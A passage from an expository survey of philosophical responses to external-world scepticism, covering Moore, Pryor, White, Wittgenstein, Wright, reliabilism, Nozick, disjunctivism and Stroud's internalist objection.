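The earlier arguments all tried to answer a sceptic who refuses to accept that there is a hyacinth by the door until someone derives its existence from facts about consciousness. Reynolds thinks this demand is unreasonable. Many philosophers since the 1930s have thought so too, though they disagree about which premise of the sceptic's argument depends on it.

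### Moore's two hands

Moore ended his 1939 lecture with a brief proof that external things exist. He held up his hands, gestured with the right and said, "Here is one hand", then gestured with the left and added, "and here is another". He concluded that two hands existed, and therefore that external things did, because part of what we mean by "a hand" is something that could exist while nobody was having any experience.

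G. E. Moore set three conditions for a proof. The premise must differ from the conclusion, the person giving the proof must know the premise, and the conclusion must follow from it. His premise was that there was a hand here and another there. This differed from his conclusion that two hands existed, because the conclusion could have been true even if the hands had been somewhere else. He thought it absurd to suggest that he did not know the premise. He compared his proof to settling whether a page contains three misprints by pointing to each of them.

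Moore admitted that he could not prove his premise, since he would first have to prove that he was not dreaming. He said he had conclusive evidence that he was awake but could not say what all of it was. But he insisted that "I can know things, which I cannot prove". Someone who starts where Moore does can accept that if he knows he has hands, he can know that he is not a handless victim of a deceiver. He rejects the first premise of the closure argument, that he cannot know he is not such a victim.

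Many readers have felt that Moore's proof begs the question. Pointing to three misprints on a page can settle a dispute about whether there are three, because the doubter already accepts that there is a book. But someone who doubts that anything external exists doubts for the same reason that Moore has hands. Wright thinks the proof has the fault he found in McKinsey's argument about water. In his view, seeing a hand gives Moore a reason to believe it is there only if he may already take for granted that there is an external world.

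### Pryor's defence

In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) argues that Moore does not need to take this for granted first. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, anyone who has an experience as of there being a hand thereby has justification for believing that there is one. This justification is immediate, meaning it does not rest on justification for believing anything else. It is only prima facie, because ordinary evidence can defeat it. If the words "You are a brain in a vat" scrolled along the bottom of Moore's visual field, he would need a reason to discount them before he could trust his eyes.

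Some of what people learn by looking is not justified in this way. A driver who sees the petrol gauge at "E" has reason to think the tank is empty only because she knows something about cars. Pryor's better examples of beliefs that are justified this way are that there is a light ahead or, when someone presses against a wall, that there is something solid in front of them.

Pryor thinks the sceptic relies on a demand that goes beyond closure, namely that experience can justify belief in a hand only if the person has some *prior* reason, not itself from the senses, to think there is no deceiver. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody has such a reason, but he denies that anybody needs one. He also answers the underdetermination argument by arguing that the experience represents a hand and not a deceiver, so it supports belief in the hand without supporting belief in the deceiver in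 the same way.

He defends this view on the grounds that people naturally hold it before they meet the sceptic, and that we may keep it until an objection forces us to give it up. He does not try to refute the sceptic from premises the sceptic would accept. He distinguishes being justified from being able to show that one is, and borrows a comparison from the American philosopher Robert Audi, who observed that a little child can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack.

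Pryor uses the same distinction to answer the charge that Moore begs the question. In *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, the French translation of a later paper, he argues that Moore's reasoning can add to his justification for believing in an external world, and that its weakness is its limited power to persuade. Suppose the driver suspects, for no good reason, that she is hallucinating the gauge. She still has good reason to think the tank is empty, but an argument that begins with what the gauge shows won't persuade her. Someone who doubts that he has hands is in the same position with Moore's proof. This is a fair defence of Moore, though it means that his proof doesn't help people who want one because they doubt the external world.

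### Jack's hands

White (2006) argues in *Problems for Dogmatism* that experience cannot do what Pryor needs it to do. *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), a course handout on his paper, gives an example. While Jack is asleep, experimenters draw one of three cards at random. If they draw card A, they cut off his hands and attach perfect fakes. If they draw B, they leave him alone. If they draw C, they cut off his hands and leave the stumps.

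Jack knows all this, so when he wakes with his arms under the sheets, the probability for him that his hands are not fakes is two thirds. Then he lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. This rules out card C and favours neither of the others, so the probability that he has real hands rises from one third to one half. But the probability that his hands are not fakes falls from two thirds to one half, so looking has made him less sure that he is not being deceived.

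The same thing happens with any hypothesis that predicts the experience. Let *H* be that I have hands, *F* that I have perfect fakes, and *E* that I seem to see hands. Since *F* guarantees *E*, learning *E* can never make *F* less probable, so it can never make not-*F* more probable. And since *H* rules out *F*, I can never be more confident of *H* than of not-*F*. Putting these together:

P(*H* | *E*) ≤ P(not-*F* | *E*) ≤ P(not-*F*)

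So for looking to make me 95 per cent sure that I have hands, I must already have been at least 95 per cent sure that I did not have fake ones. White concludes that experience justifies my belief that I have hands only if I have independent justification for ruling out such alternatives, which Pryor denied.

Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, replies that the calculation treats Jack as learning only that he *seems* to see hands. Pryor thinks the experience also directly justifies the belief that there are hands, so Jack should update on that too. Once he does, the inequality no longer holds. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, similarly denies that an experience must have the same force as the belief that one is having it.

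These replies show that White's argument needs an assumption Pryor can refuse, but they have an uncomfortable result. Suppose a woman thinks, before she opens her eyes, that there is an even chance a deceiver is about to show her a pair of hands. When she then sees hands, she should not become nearly certain that there is no deceiver, since she expected a deceiver to show her hands. Pryor could say that her suspicion defeats the justification she would otherwise get from seeing them. But then everyone else seems to need to think a deceiver unlikely before they look.

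Nicholas Silins has suggested a more modest reply. Perhaps people do need prior justification for rejecting the deceiver, but that justification is not what makes their experience a reason to believe they have hands. Similarly, a driver needs oxygen to read the gauge, but the oxygen is not part of the driver's evidence. This reply seems safer, but it leaves open where the justification comes from. Moretti thinks that if people may use virtues such as simplicity to decide how likely the deceiver was to begin with, Pryor's view probably has no force against the sceptic.

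### What inquiry rests on

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that this early confidence does not come from evidence. In notes from the last eighteen months of his life, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*, he wrote that Moore was wrong to say he *knew* he had hands. People usually claim to know something when they can say how they know it, and Moore could cite no evidence more certain than the hands themselves.

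Wittgenstein did not think this made the hands doubtful. A historian can check a story about Napoleon only if she doesn't also question whether every report of him is a forgery or a trick of the senses. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn. He therefore rejected the ideas that every belief needs support from another and that someone could doubt all beliefs at once. Descartes compared his doubt to tipping out a basket of apples to remove the rotten ones, but the man who sorts the apples still trusts his eyes.

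In *Epistemic Angst* (2016), Pritchard applies this to the closure argument. He holds that closure applies to beliefs people can reach by reasoning, and that nobody reasons their way to the conviction that they are not radically mistaken. On this view, people can know that they have hands even if they do not know that they are not radically mistaken.

A sceptic will object that a conviction people cannot do without may still be false. Stroud made much the same objection to Kant's successors, and it has force here too. Another community might treat an oracle's word as a hinge, and it is hard to see what Wittgenstein could say against them except that they live differently.

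Wright tries to answer this objection by arguing that some of these certainties are rational. He calls the right to hold them "entitlement", and in *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007) he explains it as a rational warrant that does not consist of evidence. In an earlier paper he proposed that a person is entitled to trust a presupposition of an inquiry if she has no good reason to think it false and any attempt to check it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Trust in one's senses seems to qualify, because anyone who tests her eyes has to use them to see the results. Trust in the oracle does not, since people can compare its predictions with what happens.

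Critics reply that this makes trust sensible without making it likely to be right. Descartes' lost traveller does well to keep walking in one direction, but that is no evidence that the road lies that way. Wright accepts that entitlement is not evidence, but argues that a belief can be rational without evidence. His view may be the best account of how scientists and historians can carry on with their work. But it gives someone who wants to find out whether the external world exists only a right to assume that it does, not evidence.

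### Reliable senses

Epistemic externalists such as the American philosopher Alvin Goldman think a belief needs neither evidence nor entitlement as long as it comes from a good source. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to state any justification. On this view, called reliabilism, infants and animals can know things about their surroundings.

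Reliabilists reject the underdetermination argument because it assumes that Descartes must have reasons he could find in his own consciousness. If only such reasons count, reliabilists deny that he needs any that favour the existence of the paper over a deceiver. If a reliable source also counts as a reason, a man who sees the paper has a reason to believe it is there that his deceived double lacks.

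The double soon became a problem for reliabilism. Stewart Cohen thought of the problem as a graduate student at the University of Arizona and published it with Keith Lehrer in 1983. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* describes it with two characters. Norma walks round a park and forms mostly true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki floats in a vat, where a computer gives her the same perceptions, and nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Vicki seems just as justified as Norma, since she responds to her experience exactly as she should. But her beliefs come from an unreliable source, so it seems a belief can be justified without being reliably formed.

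Goldman tried several answers. He once proposed judging a process by its reliability in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He gave this up two years later, partly because of an example in which people detect clairvoyance waves as accurately as we detect light. Their beliefs seem justified, though clairvoyance would not be reliable in a normal world. He then distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which requires only that the believer be blameless, and said that the demon's victim has the weak kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* reports Laurence BonJour's complaint that this does not explain why she seems *no less* justified than we are. Audi thought her beliefs had more in their favour than those of a brainwashed person, who may also be blameless.

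Sosa proposed to judge Vicki by our world, in which the processes she uses are reliable. Graham objects that the clairvoyants would then be right to call their own beliefs justified, while we would be wrong to call them justified. In earlier work, Graham preferred an appeal to function. On this view, vision has the function of producing true beliefs because it did so for our ancestors, and Vicki's vision is working properly in bad conditions, as a heart might beat properly in a laboratory dish. This seems the most promising of the repairs, but it suits a brain in a vat better than the bodiless mind Descartes imagined, which has no ancestors. Graham doubts that such a mind is possible.

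Other reliabilists say that Vicki's beliefs are rational but not justified. They can take this position because everyone in this debate agrees that she *knows* nothing about her surroundings. Cohen's example shows that a belief can be good in a way that does not depend on its being a good guide to the truth, but it does not show that Norma needs only this kind of goodness to know that she is in a park.

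### Tracking the truth

The American philosopher Robert Nozick offered an account of knowledge that rejects the second premise of the closure argument. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter from a book of 1981, says that a person knows something, *p*, if:

1. *p* is true.
2. The person believes *p*.
3. If *p* were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If *p* were true, the person would believe it.

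Nozick says that such a belief "tracks" the truth. The fourth condition requires that the person would still believe *p* if things were slightly different but *p* were still true, so it does not follow from the first two. He imagines a man floating in a tank whose operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank. The man meets the third condition because he would not believe this if he were not in a tank. But the operators could easily have given him some other belief, so he fails the fourth and does not know that he is in a tank.

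In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly applies the third condition to the belief that I have hands. If I had no hands, I would have lost them in something like a car accident and noticed, so I would not believe that I had them. I can therefore know that I have hands. But if I were a handless brain in a vat, everything would seem as it does now, and I would still believe that I was not one. So the sceptic is right that I cannot know I am not a brain in a vat, but wrong that I cannot know I have hands, and closure fails.

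The third condition needs some adjustment. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well, so she surely knows it. But if he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was well, and she would still believe it. Nozick answered that we should hold her method fixed. If her grandson were ill and she *looked* at him, she would not think he was well.

Giving up closure, as Nozick does, has a serious drawback. It allows someone to say that she knows she has hands but does not know that she isn't a handless brain in a vat, which sounds absurd. Alspector-Kelly replies that the oddity comes from saying this about oneself. In his example, a couple read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While the wife buys coffee, the husband asks a clerk and learns that the timetable has not changed. He can comfortably say that his wife knows when the train leaves, although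 she does not know that the timetable is unchanged. This reply weakens the objection, but the husband can say this only because he has checked, and nobody can check on everyone's behalf that we are not all brains in vats.

Nozick also has a logical difficulty. From "I have hands" it follows that I have hands or am not a handless brain in a vat. Since nobody with hands is handless, this is equivalent to saying that I am not a handless brain in a vat. Nozick accepted that if I know a claim, I can also know that claim with an "or" added, and any claim equivalent to one I know. By his own principles, then, I can know that I am not a handless brain in a vat after all. He could reject one of these steps, but both are very hard to give up. More recent tracking theories, such as the one in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, try to keep closure. If they succeed, their defenders have to answer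 the closure argument as Moore did, by saying that people who know they have hands can know that they are not in a vat.

### The petrol gauge that vouches for itself

If people can know things through a reliable source without knowing that it is reliable, they seem able to use the source to establish its own reliability. Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without ever checking it. She sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this for a month, she concludes that the gauge is extremely reliable. If it is reliable, each of her beliefs came from a reliable source, and so, it seems, did her conclusion. But she has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable. Pryor faces the same problem, because on his view someone could look at coloured cards, believe that each is the colour it appears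 to be, and conclude from her successes that her colour vision is reliable.

On Nozick's account, Roxanne does not know that her gauge is reliable, because her procedure would have led her to believe this even if the gauge were broken. But a person who used her senses to show that her senses were reliable might be no better off.

Some reliabilists instead accept that a basic source can support itself. They point out that people cannot check perception as a whole without using perception, or reasoning without reasoning. Descartes faced the same difficulty when Arnauld accused him of arguing in a circle. This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts the senses but relies on reason. It does not explain why Roxanne's procedure seems so worthless. A reliabilist should probably say that a test is worth something only if the source could have failed it. The senses can fail such a test because they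 often contradict one another, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight.

### What the victim does not have

The views so far allow that Norma and Vicki have the same experiences and the same evidence. In *A Dilemma for Dogmatism*, Haddock objects that a person could not intelligibly take "it seems to me as if there is a hand" as justifying the belief that there is one. Pryor can answer that having the experience is enough and nobody has to cite it. But people asked how they know about the hand usually give a better reason, that they *see* it.

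The philosopher John McDowell argues that when it looks to me as if there is a fire, either I am seeing the fire itself or it merely looks to me as if there is one. The two cases need not share a state from which I have to infer the fire. This is disjunctivism, the view that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of state even when the subject cannot tell them apart. Pritchard defends a version in which a person who sees a sheet of paper has a reason to believe it is there, namely that she sees it. She could not have this reason if there were no paper. Her deceived double lacks it, so on this view the first premise of the underdetermination argument is false.

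One objection is that the reason does not help the woman if the two cannot tell their situations apart. Pritchard replies that a person can have better reason to believe one thing than another without being able to tell them apart by looking. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a zoo visitor sees what looks like a zebra. She could not distinguish it by sight from a cleverly painted mule, but what she knows about zoos gives her reason to think it is a zebra.

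This is right about zebras, but it is less clear that it helps against the deceiver, who would also have produced everything she thinks she knows about zoos. If she can know by reflection alone that she *sees* the paper, she also seems able to work out by reflection alone that there is paper, which is as surprising as learning in this way that there is water. Pritchard answers that her reflection only uses what she has already learned by sight, so she has learned nothing about the world without her eyes. This answer avoids McKinsey's absurdity, but it also means that she cannot settle by reflection whether she learned anything by sight.

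Williamson reaches a similar result by identifying a person's evidence with what she knows. If Norma knows that she is in a park, that fact is part of her evidence and guarantees that there is a park. Vicki does not know that she is in a park, so she has less evidence. People resist this because they assume that Norma can always tell what her evidence is, which would let her tell that she is not Vicki. Williamson denies the assumption for the same reason he denies that the woman on the cold morning can always tell whether she feels cold.

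The deceived victim, Vicki, is a difficulty here too. Williamson says that her beliefs are blameless but not justified. Michael Bergmann thinks that disjunctivists, and philosophers who explain evidence in terms of knowledge, underestimate the appeal of scepticism because they reject the widespread intuition that she is justified. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, tries to keep what is right in both positions. He argues that our evidence includes publicly known facts about the world, as it plainly does in science, but also some things that are not knowledge. Vicki can then have enough evidence to be justified, even though Norma has more.

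This seems an improvement, since a scientist who reports her evidence talks about rocks and readings and seldom about how things seem to her. In *Contextualism and the Problem of the External World*, Ram Neta uses a related thought to explain why scepticism is appealing. He argues that by disqualifying certain mental states as evidence, the sceptic creates the gap between evidence and the world that he then says we cannot cross. But the sceptic can ask why Norma should suppose that she has the richer evidence, since Vicki supposes the same about herself.

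### "If our senses are reliable"

Internalists make this complaint against all these views. Barry Stroud argued that externalism gives people only the conditional conclusion that if their senses are reliable, they know a great deal about the world. To find out whether they do know it, they need to know whether their senses are reliable. The same difficulty arises if "have reliable senses" is replaced with "see the paper" or "know that there is a park". Nozick's claim that he would notice if he lost his hands depends on a similar condition, since it is true only if he is not already in a vat.

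Nozick did not think this a failure, since he said he was trying to explain how knowledge is *possible* given that the sceptic's stories are coherent, not to convince the sceptic. The closure argument was supposed to show that nobody could know about the paper, even if the paper is really there. If Nozick, Pryor or Goldman is right, it does not show this, and the sceptic has to offer some reason to think we are in fact deceived.

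Externalists can also go beyond the conditional. They can study eyes, light and brains, find that vision is generally accurate, and conclude that people know many things by sight. This research relies on the senses, but on their account it can still produce knowledge, including the knowledge that one knows. Internalists want assurance that their faculties are reliable before relying on any of them. Externalists think no creature could have that, because a person would have to get it by thinking, and she could then ask whether her thinking is reliable.

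This is a strong reply, because Descartes never managed to certify his reason without using it. But it gives up the perfect knowledge that he wanted and denied to the atheist geometer. Externalists think that most human knowledge is like the geometer's. Norma and Vicki can each say, with equal conviction, that her senses are reliable and that she therefore knows she is in a park. Externalists accept this, but hold that Norma is right and Vicki is wrong.
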